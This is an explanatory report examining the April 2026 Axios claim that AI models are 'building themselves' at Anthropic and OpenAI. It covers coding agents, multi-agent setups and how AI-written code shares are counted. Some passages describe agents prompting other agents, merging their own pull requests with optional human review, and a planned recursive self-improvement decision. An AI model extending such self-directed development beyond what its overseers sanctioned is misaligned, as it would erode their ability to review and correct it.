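# AI-written code at Anthropic and OpenAI: the Axios report of April 2026 and the evidence behind it

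## What did Axios report in April 2026, and where did its statements come from?

Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies that develop large AI models and sell access to them. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. Both also write a great deal of software, from the apps their customers use to the systems that train, test and run the models. Until a few years ago people wrote all of this code, but the models now write much of it. By early 2026, prominent engineers at both companies were announcing that they no longer wrote code by hand. The announcements drew attention well beyond the software industry because a company that can use AI to write its software may also be able to build its next AI faster.

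The tool behind the change is the coding agent, an AI model that can read and edit files, run programs and tests, and repeat until a task is done. Anthropic's is Claude Code and OpenAI's is Codex. A chatbot can also write code, but the programmer has to copy it into an editor, run it, and report any errors back. An agent does these steps itself. In *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic report of June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark date the chatbot stage to 2023 to 2025 and say that agents able to edit whole files came after it. They write that today's agents run code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents.

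Programmers on a team usually change shared code by submitting a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that other people or automatic checks review. If it passes, somebody merges it into the codebase that everyone works from. A pull request can change one line or several thousand. Agents now produce whole pull requests. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *OpenAI Codex Team*, Hanson Wang and Alexander Embiricos of OpenAI describe a version of Codex that took a short task description, worked alone for up to 30 minutes and returned a complete pull request. Plenty of code never reaches that stage, such as a script that a researcher runs once and deletes, so the meaning of a percentage of "the code" depends on whether such code is counted.

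### The column

On 29 April 2026, Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen, two of the co-founders of the American news site Axios, published a *Behind the Curtain* column headlined "We've been warned". They meant it as an alarm for the general public, following one they had addressed to business leaders a year before. They began by promising "Six facts. No hyperbole. All in the past 60 days." One of the six is that OpenAI and Anthropic say their most powerful coding models are "now building themselves". The others concern the growth of the AI business, a Claude model that Anthropic judged too dangerous for general release, falling transparency, two attacks on the home of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and a $2 trillion fall in the value of software companies.

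Axios then gives each fact its own paragraph. The one on coding begins "AI is now building AI" and briefly lists its evidence. In late January, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said AI generates "[p]retty much 100%" of Anthropic's code. The company's "official position" is "We build Claude with Claude." At OpenAI "the same pattern holds", since a senior researcher there publicly said he no longer writes code by hand. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (the column gives only his title), set 2028 as the target for a fully autonomous AI researcher. A co-founder of Anthropic expects a decision between 2027 and 2030 on whether to let AI improve itself recursively, a step the co-founder called "the ultimate risk".

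In this paragraph, VandeHei and Allen assembled public statements into an argument, as columnists normally do, and included no new reporting. The paragraph is therefore as reliable as those statements, which anyone can check.

Axios (2026) ran a shorter, blunter version of the column in its morning newsletter that day. It printed the six one-line facts and the general warnings under both authors' names, and invited readers to see the rest on the site. The paragraph with Cherny, the OpenAI researcher and the 2028 target appeared only on the site. Subscribers who read only the newsletter were therefore told, on the companies' word, that the models were building themselves, but saw none of the evidence.

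### Anthropic and "pretty much 100%"

Cherny is well placed to know how Anthropic's engineers use AI to write code, but he also has a stake in the subject. According to Platformer, a technology newsletter, he joined Anthropic in September 2024 after five years as an engineer at Meta, and Claude Code grew out of a small tool he had made to tell him what song he was listening to. When he released the first version inside the company, a fifth of Anthropic's engineers used it on the first day. By 2026, Claude Code was one of the company's best-known products and he was its public face.

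The "pretty much 100%" comes from Cherny's reply to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on the social network X. In *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, published in Fortune on 29 January 2026, the reporter Beatrice Nolan (2026) quotes the phrase in context. Cherny wrote mostly about himself. He said that Claude had written all of his code for more than two months, that he did not "even make small edits by hand", and that he had shipped 22 pull requests the day before and 27 the day before that. *No longer writing code*, a report on the technology site devby.io, reproduces the post's first lines, in which Cherny suggests that his own team, Claude Code, may indicate where things are headed.

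Cherny could hardly be mistaken about his own work, and he had given figures for it before. Willison (2025), the programmer Simon Willison's blog, reproduces a post from late December in which Cherny counted 259 merged pull requests in thirty days, with 40,000 lines added and 38,000 removed, all written by Claude Code running on Opus 4.5. That is between eight and nine pull requests a day, averaging about 150 added lines each. The days he mentioned in January were roughly three times as busy. He gave no comparable figures for his remark about the rest of Anthropic, which looks like an estimate based on talking to many colleagues.

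An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the AI-written share of code was between 70% and 90% company-wide and about 90% for Claude Code itself. Both figures appear a few paragraphs below Cherny's "pretty much 100%" in the same article, but VandeHei and Allen used neither. By April, the company-wide range had also appeared in a second Fortune article by Nolan, published in February, and in the devby.io report, which described it as the company's slightly more cautious stance.

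The gap is larger than "slightly" suggests. At 70%, people were still writing three lines in every ten, rather than practically none. Oddly, the team that makes the tool came out at about 90%, lower than Cherny's estimate for the whole company, even though he leads that team and his own share was 100%. The figures may not measure the same thing. Cherny could have been thinking of the code people were producing that month, and the spokesperson of a longer period, or of every part of the company, including those slow to adopt the tool. Neither of them explained, and Nolan reports no method for either number.

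Later evidence favours the spokesperson. In June, Anthropic published a measured figure of more than 80% of merged code (Fortune, 2026), which fits the January range even though it came after four more months of better models. Cherny's "pretty much" was probably conversational. He used it again that summer when he said that Anthropic's automated reviewers catch "pretty much every bug", and another Fortune writer remarked that the claim depended heavily on those two words (Fortune, 2026).

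He has support from inside the company. Mike Krieger, who leads Anthropic's Labs group, told the Cisco AI Summit on 3 February 2026 that "for most products at Anthropic it's effectively 100% just Claude writing". ITPro's *Anthropic Labs chief Mike Krieger claims Claude is essentially writing itself* reports the exchange, in which Krieger also said "Claude is now writing Claude". He was defending a March 2025 forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. Krieger recalled that "people thought it was crazy" at the time.

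VandeHei and Allen did not cite Krieger, though his statement would have served them better than the slogan they chose. It is also narrower than Cherny's, since "most products" leaves out some products and everything that is not a product. Cherny, Krieger and the spokesperson could all have been right if product teams were near 100% and other parts of Anthropic were well below it, but this is a guess. Cherny and Krieger both work on products, and both were speaking in public about a tool their employer sells. Nolan noted that people in the industry have reasons to promote their own tools.

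The slogan "We build Claude with Claude" is the weakest item in the paragraph. It comes from Anthropic's early February 2026 post launching Claude Opus 4.6, where it opens a section called "First impressions". The post goes on to say that Anthropic's engineers write code with Claude Code every day and that every new model is first tested on the company's own work. It then gives impressions of the new model, for instance that it moves quickly through the easy parts of a task and sometimes overthinks simple ones. The slogan is meant to tell customers that the people praising the model have used it. It is official because Anthropic published it, but calling it a "position" suggests that the company had answered a question about how much of Claude is Claude's work. The post describes engineers writing the code with Claude Code as a tool, and it gives no percentage.

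### One researcher at OpenAI, and a date

For OpenAI, the column cites one unnamed person. The most likely candidate is Roon, a popular pseudonymous X account that belongs to an OpenAI researcher. Asked what share of their coding AI models now did, Roon replied, "100%, I don't write code anymore." Nolan quoted this in the January article directly after Cherny, and the column also puts its OpenAI example after Cherny. The identification is an inference from that match. VandeHei and Allen do not say whom they meant, and another OpenAI researcher may have made a similar remark. If it was Roon, VandeHei and Allen added the word "senior". Nolan wrote "an OpenAI researcher", and The Decoder's *OpenAI developer predicts programmers will soon "declare bankruptcy"* uses only "developer".

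Whoever it was, one person's habits cannot show that "the same pattern holds" across a company, and Roon's post describes only Roon's own. Roon is cheerful about this subject, writing in another post that programming "always sucked", but not uncritical, as The Decoder's headline indicates. Roon expected many developers to admit before long that they no longer fully understood the code they were submitting. Roon thought this would cause system failures that were harder than usual to debug, though people would eventually fix them.

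Some outlets had already referred to the single researcher in the plural before Axios took up the story. Fortune's headline spoke of "top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI", which is true if it means one from each company. On 2 February, eWeek's *'I Don't Write Code Anymore'* (2026) reported that engineers at both companies said AI writes 100% of their "production code", meaning the code that runs in live products. Neither Cherny nor Roon had used the term in the posts that eWeek quotes, and a researcher may well write little production code. The devby.io headline went further, claiming that the engineers had handed over 100% of their *work*. VandeHei and Allen were more careful and kept the researcher in the singular, as did dev.ua's *Behind the scenes of AI*, a Ukrainian retelling of their column.

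Stronger evidence about OpenAI was available by then. In February, Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, an article on OpenAI's own site, described a team that had spent five months building a software product without manually writing any code, tests or documentation. In March, LeadDev's *OpenAI says "there are easily 1,000x engineers now"* (2026) reported that Codex was generating over 90% of the code of its own app. These are single projects, and the first was a deliberate experiment, so they do not provide a figure for the whole company. JBizNews' *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Says AI Went From Writing 20% To 80%* does not provide one either. It reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at an event at the investment firm Sequoia Capital that the tools had gone from writing 20% "of your code" to 80% within December, but "your" seems to mean programmers in general, not OpenAI's in particular.

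Pachocki would have been the best source, because he is a named and very senior person who has described on the record both the change and its limits, but the column cites him only for the 2028 date. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* summarises an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review. A year before the interview, he typed all his code himself in a plain text editor and refused even autocomplete. By the time of the interview, AI was doing in a weekend experiments that would once have taken him a week to code, but he would not let it "take the reins and design the whole thing".

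The Axios column accurately calls the date a "target". OpenAI announced in a livestream in autumn 2025 that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and in September 2026 it still gave that month as its goal. Other reporters had presented the goal as a forecast. The Information, covering the livestream, wrote of a "very specific prediction" by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. A prediction is a claim about what will probably happen, whereas a company can miss a target that it always thought ambitious. Readers who mistake the target for a prediction will think Pachocki more certain than he may be.

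"Fully autonomous" is a loose description, as OpenAI's term is "automated". In the interview, Pachocki described something like a whole research lab inside a data centre, but added that "you still want people in charge and setting the goals".

The promise about the past 60 days does not hold for this paragraph. Sixty days before 29 April was 28 February. Fortune had reported Cherny's and Roon's posts in the same article 90 days before the column appeared, and the column itself dates Cherny's post to late January. Opus 4.6 launched in early February. The 2028 target was half a year old, and Axios had already reported it in January in *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026), which credited the statement to Altman. Pachocki kept repeating the date in interviews during 2026, which is the closest this item comes to the 60-day window.

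This small error makes a handful of remarks from one winter, several of them from a single news story, look like a burst of new confirmation. It does not exaggerate how much code AI was writing, since agents were better in April than in January and the share is more likely to have risen than fallen.

### "Now building themselves"

The summary line is the boldest claim VandeHei and Allen made about coding, and they attributed it to the companies. OpenAI's nearest statement is in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (5 February 2026), which called the company's new coding model "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". "Instrumental" here describes a tool that people used, as OpenAI went on to say that the Codex team used early versions of the model to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results.

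A model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers on thousands of chips over weeks or months, until the model does well at its tasks. People have to decide what data to train on, which method to use and what to reward. Engineers write the software that carries out the training and keep it running when something breaks. Afterwards they test the model and build a product around it. AI can write most of the code at each stage while people still make the decisions, and it can write nearly all of a product's code without changing the underlying model.

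OpenAI's examples are mostly of engineering work. Its researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run, track patterns during training, propose fixes, and build applications that showed how the new model's behaviour differed from that of older ones. Its engineers used Codex on the harness, the software around a model that connects it to files and tools, and on faults that users were running into. After the launch, the model adjusted the number of chips in service as traffic rose and fell.

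Two further examples come closer to research. One researcher wanted to know how much more work the new model got done in each turn of a conversation. The model wrote simple text-matching rules to estimate this, such as counting how often it had to ask the user for clarification, then ran them over all the session logs and wrote a report. In the other example, a data scientist puzzled by odd results from early testing worked with the model to build new ways of processing and charting the data. Codex then summarised thousands of data points in under three minutes. Both analyses would have taken a person some time, but in each case a person supplied the question. The post does not describe the model choosing what its successor should learn or how to train it.

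On the day of the launch, Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) objected that headlines saying Codex had built itself were overstated. It pointed out that some other software companies were also using AI to manage deployments, debug and handle test results. The objection is fair, although it matters somewhat that the software in this case was a more capable AI model. OpenAI said the help had been a "powerful acceleration" of its teams but did not quantify it.

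VandeHei and Allen's exaggeration has a basis in their sources' wording. The phrase "instrumental in creating itself" encourages it, and Krieger's "Claude is now writing Claude" comes very close to stating it. But Krieger was talking about products, as his next remarks make clear, and the name Claude covers both the model and the apps around it. Anthropic's main example was also an app: Cowork, a file-management agent for people who do not program, which Cherny's team built in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code. In June, Favaro and Clark wrote that Anthropic had not reached the point where a system designs and builds its own successor without people directing each step.

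Nolan (2026) had published a more exact description in February. In *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution*, she wrote that the models were "materially helping to build more advanced iterations of themselves". She also wrote that the engineers had largely stopped writing code line by line but were still building software by directing AI systems that wrote the code.

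## How does code get written when the engineers do not type it?

An engineer who works through a coding agent starts by describing a task in ordinary language, such as fixing some failing tests. The language model inside the agent can only read and produce text, so it needs the harness around it to open files and run programs. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the two work together in OpenAI's Codex. The harness sends the model the engineer's request, standing instructions and a list of the tools it can use. The model can reply with a message to the engineer, which ends the turn, or with a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the text and sends everything back to the model. This loop can repeat hundreds of times in one turn.

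Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of fixing failing tests. Claude might run the tests to see which ones fail, read the error messages, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. If a test still fails, the new error message is added to the text the model reads, and the model tries something else. Agents correct themselves this way, and it works best when they have something definite to check against. In Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, members of the Claude Code team advise engineers to write down their manual checks for the agent. For a change to a web page, an engineer could tell the agent to open the page in a browser, click the new button, look for errors, and start again if any step fails.

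For larger changes, the engineer can first switch Claude Code to a mode where it explores the code and proposes a plan without editing anything. While it works, the engineer can interrupt it or type a correction, which the model receives before its next step. Permission settings determine what it may do without asking. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a bad edit is easy to undo, but it cannot undo changes to a remote database.

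Long tasks can also produce more text than a model can take in at once, because the text grows at every step. Near the limit, the harness replaces the conversation so far with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost. Engineers therefore put lasting instructions in a file that the agent loads at the start of every session.

When the change is ready, the agent can open a pull request. Continuous integration, a system that automatically tests every proposed change, then runs, and the agent can read any failures and fix them. The code also needs review. Cherny said in a June 2026 interview that at Anthropic, Claude does the review and a person still approves the result (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’*).

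### One engineer, several agents

An agent can spend minutes or hours on a task, so the engineer can start another task in the meantime. Each agent works in its own copy of the codebase, called a worktree, so that its edits don't interfere with another agent's. Anthropic's *Parallel sessions and subagents*, a page from a training course, advises engineers to split the work into tasks that touch different files and to run tasks that share files one after another. Anthropic's *Agent view* describes a screen that sorts sessions by whether they need input, are still working or have finished. An engineer could have one agent fixing a bug, a second reviewing a pull request and a third investigating an unreliable test, and check on them only when one needs an answer.

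Agents can also start other agents. In its guide to running agents in parallel, Anthropic describes a command that splits one large change among 5 to 30 subagents, each with its own worktree. Running more agents costs more, but according to the course page, the practical limit is how much work one person can review properly. The page suggests starting with two or three sessions.

Cherny, who was shipping more than twenty pull requests a day in January, said in the June interview that he had been managing a few hundred agents that morning, and that on some days the number reached thousands or tens of thousands. Nobody can review the work of ten thousand agents in a day. He can run that many because other agents direct most of them. In most Claude Code sessions, he said, "it's actually another Claude that does the prompting". The number of agents is therefore a poor measure of how much a person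 is supervising or how much finished work comes out.

The Claude Code team describes several ways to hand over more of the supervision. An engineer can set a condition, such as a speed score for a web page, and limit the number of attempts. Each time the agent tries to stop, a second model checks the condition and sends the agent back to work if the page is still too slow. A timer can restart an agent every five minutes to answer comments on a pull request. An agent can also start work with nobody present, for example by collecting new bug reports every hour and trying to fix them. Cherny said on stage that on many mornings he finds finished pull requests for ideas Claude came up with after scanning bug reports and messages. He hasn't set these specific tasks, but he decides whether to accept the results.

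OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, shows that a growing number of its researchers also run four or more agents at once, though the count includes agents that other agents started.

### A crash and 800 fixes

In Anthropic's June report, Favaro and Clark describe how Claude fixed a problem with a routine upgrade, which had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, the programs that train the company's models. An engineer gave Claude access to the company's computers and a little text about the problem. Claude worked through the running jobs and tested one environment setting at a time. These settings change how a program behaves without changing its code. Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, a switch that helps programmers look for faults. It showed that the flag reliably produced the crash and then confirmed a fix. The work took about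 two hours, and Favaro and Clark say it would normally take two to three days.

The problem suited an agent well because each guess had a clear test, since a job either crashed or kept running, and most of the work was trying one possibility after another. The engineer did not need to know where the fault was or how to look for it. Favaro and Clark mean this kind of work when they write that people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method.

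The example is also a success that they chose to report, and nobody traced the same fault by hand for comparison. They count the crash investigation among the most open-ended tasks that staff give Claude. In May 2026, another copy of Claude judged that Claude clearly succeeded without needing correction in 76% of sessions on such tasks. In the other 24%, it failed, needed a person's correction or left the outcome unclear.

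Their other example is work that people had put off. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that together cut one class of API errors (failures in the connections between programs) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. That is a little under one fix per working day, a believable pace for someone who has to understand other people's code before changing it.

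Anthropic would never have assigned an engineer to the job for four years, so it did not save that much of anyone's time. Favaro and Clark present the fixes as work that would not otherwise have happened. The benefit was the fall in errors, and its value depends on how much trouble the errors had been causing, which they do not say. Extra work of this kind was already common in August 2025, when 132 engineers and researchers surveyed by Anthropic (2025), their employer, estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not have been done without it. Their examples included documentation, small tools and charts that were nice to have.

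### OpenAI's product with no hand-written code

The OpenAI team that Lopopolo describes had a rule that its engineers would not type code. The team started with an empty code repository in late August 2025, and for the next five months only Codex wrote to it. Three engineers directed the agents at first, and the team later grew to seven. By the end, they had about a million lines of code, including tests, documentation and internal tools, and had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. Hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

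Progress was slow at first. Lopopolo attributes this to the environment rather than the model, since Codex did not yet have the tools or structure it needed. When it failed at something, the engineers asked what was missing and had Codex build it. They enabled Codex to launch a separate copy of the app for every change, click through it in a browser and read its logs. They also tried putting all their guidance in one big file, but it crowded out the task and soon went out of date. A file of about 100 lines that pointed to other documents worked better. Decisions the team made in chat also had to go into the repository, because Codex could not access them anywhere else.

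Codex reviewed its own changes, asked other agents to review them, and revised the code until those agents approved it. People could review a pull request but did not have to, and agents often merged their own. Eventually, Codex could work from a single prompt to reproduce a reported bug, record a video of it, fix it, record a second video of the app working, and merge the pull request. It called on a person only when the task required judgement. Lopopolo warns that this depended heavily on how the team had set up the repository, and that other projects should not expect it without a similar investment.

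The approach also created work. Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the code, including poor ones, and the team used to spend every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up what Lopopolo calls "AI slop". They later wrote their standards down as rules and set background agents to look for violations, so that most clean-ups took less than a minute to review. Lopopolo does not say whether the one-tenth estimate accounts for those Fridays. A new product is an easier test than an old one, because the engineers have no existing code to understand and no long-standing customers to keep satisfied. The team does not know whether the design will stay coherent over several years.

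The engineers spent their time choosing priorities, turning users' feedback into criteria that the agents' work had to meet, and checking results. They also worked on the setup, which Lopopolo now considers the hardest part of the job.

### What people still decide

In August 2025, when Lopopolo's team was just starting, Anthropic's staff were delegating much less. Respondents to Anthropic's survey used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of it. Some took this to mean work that needed no checking, and others work that needed only a light check.

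In interviews, the engineers described giving Claude tasks that were easy to check, unimportant or dull. They kept high-level design and decisions that required taste or knowledge of the company. Sometimes they made a change themselves because explaining a codebase they knew well would have taken longer. Many expected this division of work to change as the models improved. The best models they had that summer were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, so their answers are weak evidence about 2026.

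The survey still helps interpret the later claims about 100%. An engineer can have an agent type every line without fully delegating any of the work, by following each step, correcting the agent often and checking the result closely.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures how people and agents divide the decisions. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. They are Claude Code users in general and include managers, scientists, lawyers and salespeople, though software and data workers are the largest group. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. It classed decisions about what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished as planning, and decisions such as which files to change and what code to write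 as execution.

On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around ten actions per prompt. It took about 16 when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the person kept control of the execution.

People who knew more about the task got more work out of each prompt. Sessions rated as expert averaged 12 actions and 3,200 words of output per prompt, against five actions and 600 words for novices. The rating measured knowledge of the subject, not programming skill, so an accountant who had never used Python but knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce would count as an expert. Novice sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or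 higher. This suggests that specifying the work well helps, but Anthropic's models judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so some people may have looked more expert because their sessions went smoothly.

The 70% figure probably overstates how much people plan across all use of Claude Code. Anthropic excluded non-interactive use, which it calls a substantial share of activity and which presumably includes many of the sessions in which one Claude prompts another. Anthropic's engineers may also delegate more to Claude than its customers do. In the 2025 staff study, Claude Code was already completing about 20 actions before it needed a person's input, twice the average per prompt in the larger sample, though the two studies may have counted actions differently.

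In spring 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki similarly trusted agents with experiments but not with the design of a whole system. According to The Decoder, he also told MIT Technology Review that the tools do not help every developer equally. Hvylya's *Nobody really edits code anymore* quotes him from the same interview on how his colleagues' job had changed: "Instead, you manage a group of Codex agents."

Pachocki explained the limit more fully in a podcast that April, transcribed by The Transcript Desk in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. He expected systems in 2026 to take on a specific idea for improving a model, or an instruction to run an evaluation differently, but he did not expect people to be able to simply tell them to make the models better. To build something larger, a person still needed "an overarching vision" of which pieces fit together. One likely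 reason is that a researcher can soon see whether an experiment ran properly and can throw the code away afterwards, while a design mistake in a large system may not show until a lot of other code depends on it.

OpenAI's later figures show that people still had to step in. In the six months before September 2026, agents successfully completed tasks for its researchers that would have taken a person four to eight hours, but more than half of those tasks needed at least one human intervention.

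## What share of the code is AI-written, and what is being counted?

A software company whose engineers work this way could truthfully report that AI writes 50%, 80%, 90% or "100%" of its code, depending on which code it counts and how it distinguishes AI-written lines from human-written ones.

The narrowest common count includes only merged code. A wider count adds one-off scripts and experiments that researchers keep in their folders. Agents tend to write a larger share of this throwaway code because it is easy to request and nobody has to maintain it, so including it raises the percentage.

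Merged code also contains files that neither a person nor an AI wrote. When a programmer adds an outside library, an ordinary program may produce a file of several thousand lines recording the exact version of every component. Other programs turn a short description of a data format into pages of code. If the company includes these files in the total, they lower the AI's share.

The company also needs a way to tell whether an engineer or an AI wrote each line. It can have the agent tag its own changes, for example, but this misses some AI-written code. If an engineer pastes code from a chat window into a file, the code has no tag and counts as the engineer's.

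In an invented example, a company merges 10,000 lines of code in one month. Claude wrote 8,000 of them with a tag and another 500 without one. Ordinary programs generated 1,200 lines, and people typed the remaining 300. The staff also ran 20,000 lines of one-off scripts, of which Claude wrote 19,800.

| What the company counts | Claude's lines | All lines | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged lines, as tagged | 8,000 | 10,000 | 80% |
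| The same, without auto-generated files | 8,000 | 8,800 | 91% |
| The same, with the missing tags corrected | 8,500 | 8,800 | 97% |
| The same, plus one-off scripts | 28,300 | 28,800 | 98% |

People at this company typed 500 lines in the month, including the scripts. If one engineer in ten typed all of them, the other nine could each report "100%" for their own work. If the tags had caught only 5,000 of Claude's 8,500 merged lines, the first row would show 50%.

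The share can also rise without anybody typing less. *Claim Chowder* (2026), a March post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, suggested that people might be writing about as many lines as they had a year earlier, while AI added perhaps ten times as much, much of it for apps and services that nobody would otherwise have built. AI's share would then be 91%. The blog offered these numbers as a guess about programming in general. At Anthropic, where engineers say they have stopped typing, people are probably writing less code and AI is probably also adding code that would not otherwise exist.

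### Amodei's 90%

In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Amodei made the forecast that Krieger later defended, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* quotes his remarks. He was more careful about the next stage, saying that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of the code. He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions.

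He did not say whose code he meant. If he meant programmers everywhere, his forecast had plainly failed by September 2025, when The Information ran a column on why it "hasn't panned out". The reporters asked Claude to grade the forecast and got an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code, but only 20 to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is thin evidence, though Claude is made by Anthropic and so is unlikely to have been biased against the company. Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the startup Julius AI, told the reporters that AI might well be writing or drafting 90% of frontend code, the part of a website or app that users see, but a significantly lower share of the code behind it.

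Amodei defended the forecast by applying it to his own company. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, and that people had thought him wrong because the company had not fired 90% of its engineers. In October he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Several news articles then reported the 90% figure without that qualification.

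Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, checked the claim that month and concluded that it was false. He compared Amodei's statements with information from other sources, including private conversations with Anthropic employees. He believed AI was writing around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams, but "more like 50%" across the company. He thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if the count included all code of any use, including scripts run only once, but he warned that this was hard to measure and depended heavily on what was counted.

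Amodei's "many teams" and Greenblatt's 50% can both be true. If three of ten equally productive teams were at 90% and the other seven at 33%, the company's overall share would be about 50%. Greenblatt's two estimates, 50% and 90%, are also compatible. Suppose Claude wrote half of 10,000 merged lines and all of the throwaway code. About 6,700 lines of throwaway code would bring Claude's share of the total to 70%, halfway between the two estimates, and 40,000 would bring it to 90%. Researchers who run experiments all day could easily produce the smaller amount, and perhaps the larger.

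Greenblatt cited no measurements, so his 50% is a well-informed outsider's estimate, but he was unusually clear about what he would count. He included code that an employee might have written, even if nobody would have bothered to write it without AI. He excluded code that models generate during their own training, and probably one-off code that nobody merged. He thought most people who heard the 90% figure would imagine something close to merged lines, which seems right.

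He also doubted that the percentage meant much for productivity, guessing that even a true 90% would less than double what engineers got done. One of his reasons was that Anthropic's staff may use Claude wherever they can, to learn how to get the most from it and to test the company's own product. This would raise the AI-written share even when engineers could have typed the code just as quickly. The OpenAI team that forbade its engineers to type code is the extreme case, since its rule fixed the share at 100% before the work began.

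Greenblatt read Amodei's range as giving about a 65% chance that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. He himself expected it to take 9 to 15 months from the date of the forecast, or until between December 2025 and June 2026. He asked Anthropic to put the number in a more official document and explain how the company had measured it.

### Anthropic's measurement

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before the first public version of Claude Code was released in February 2025.

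Anthropic explains in a footnote that it counts the lines of code merged to production, meaning code that goes into the systems the company runs, and calculates the share it can attribute to Claude. It describes the result as conservative for two reasons. Its attribution system has gaps, so it misses some of Claude's work, and the lines it does not attribute to Claude include auto-generated code and other material that no person wrote by hand. According to the same footnote, the company's leaders had publicly given higher estimates, of 90% or more, because they included scripts and experimental code, as Greenblatt had suspected.

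Anthropic does not give the size of the gaps or the number of auto-generated lines, or explain how it counts a change that Claude drafts and an engineer partly rewrites. If the system credits the whole change to Claude, the 80% is too high, but the footnote mentions only errors that would make it too low. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, used a looser definition. It described the 80% as Claude's "authorship or co-authorship", which could include code that an engineer mostly wrote with some help from Claude. Anthropic's wording is "authored by Claude".

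A fairer count would put Claude's share above 80%, but how far above depends on the other 20 lines in every hundred. The share would reach 90% if about 10 of them were untagged work by Claude, if about 11 were auto-generated and therefore excluded from the count, or with some mixture of the two.

A second number in the report suggests that the tags undercount Claude's code. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, when Claude wrote almost none of it. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would therefore merge 800 in 2026. If Claude's share is just over 80%, nearly 160 of those lines would not be tagged as Claude's, which is nearly 60% more than the engineer's entire output in 2024. People who say they have given up writing code are very unlikely to be typing that much more of it. If they typed as much as in 2024,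 hand-written code would make up an eighth of the total, and if they typed half as much, a sixteenth. This estimate is rough because it combines a figure for the typical engineer with a share for the whole company, but it makes a true share of around 90% or higher more believable than one of 80%.

Amodei was therefore wrong about the date. His six months ended in September 2025, and Greenblatt's estimate of the AI-written share of merged code a month later was about 50%. In May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast, the measured share was above 80% and the actual share perhaps 90%. Amodei might have been right only if throwaway code is included, since it could have brought the total near 90% by the autumn of 2025, but he had said nothing to suggest that he meant to include it.

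He was right, though, on the larger point that AI's share of the code would rise sharply. When he spoke in March 2025, Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code had only recently been in the low single digits. A prediction then of 30% for the following spring would have missed by more than his did. His remark about "essentially all" of the code within twelve months is harder to judge, because he said only that it might happen. By March 2026 it was true of individuals such as Cherny, while Anthropic's spokesperson had recently put the company-wide share at 70% to 90%.

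Greenblatt's forecast did better. The May figure falls in the fourteenth month, inside his window. If only tagged lines count, Anthropic has not shown that it reached 90% in time, and "more than 80%" could mean 81% or 89%. But Greenblatt's rules would presumably exclude the auto-generated files, since no employee would have written them by hand, and would credit Claude with its untagged lines, so by those rules he was probably right.

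Amodei had by then made a bolder forecast. Nolan reported that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Amodei said the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. The share of code lines written by AI can't be used to test that forecast, because it doesn't measure planning or checking.

### Brockman's 80%

For OpenAI, the closest figure to a company-wide number is the 80% that Brockman mentioned at Sequoia Capital's event in April 2026. Many readers saw it in headlines such as The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026), which relied on a Business Insider report.

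The transcript, *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), confirms that he was talking about programmers in general. The interviewer had asked how startup founders should build their companies when the models keep improving. Brockman advised them to "lean in" and offered December's jump from 20% to 80% as evidence of how useful the tools had become. In his next sentence, he extended the shift to all work people do on computers.

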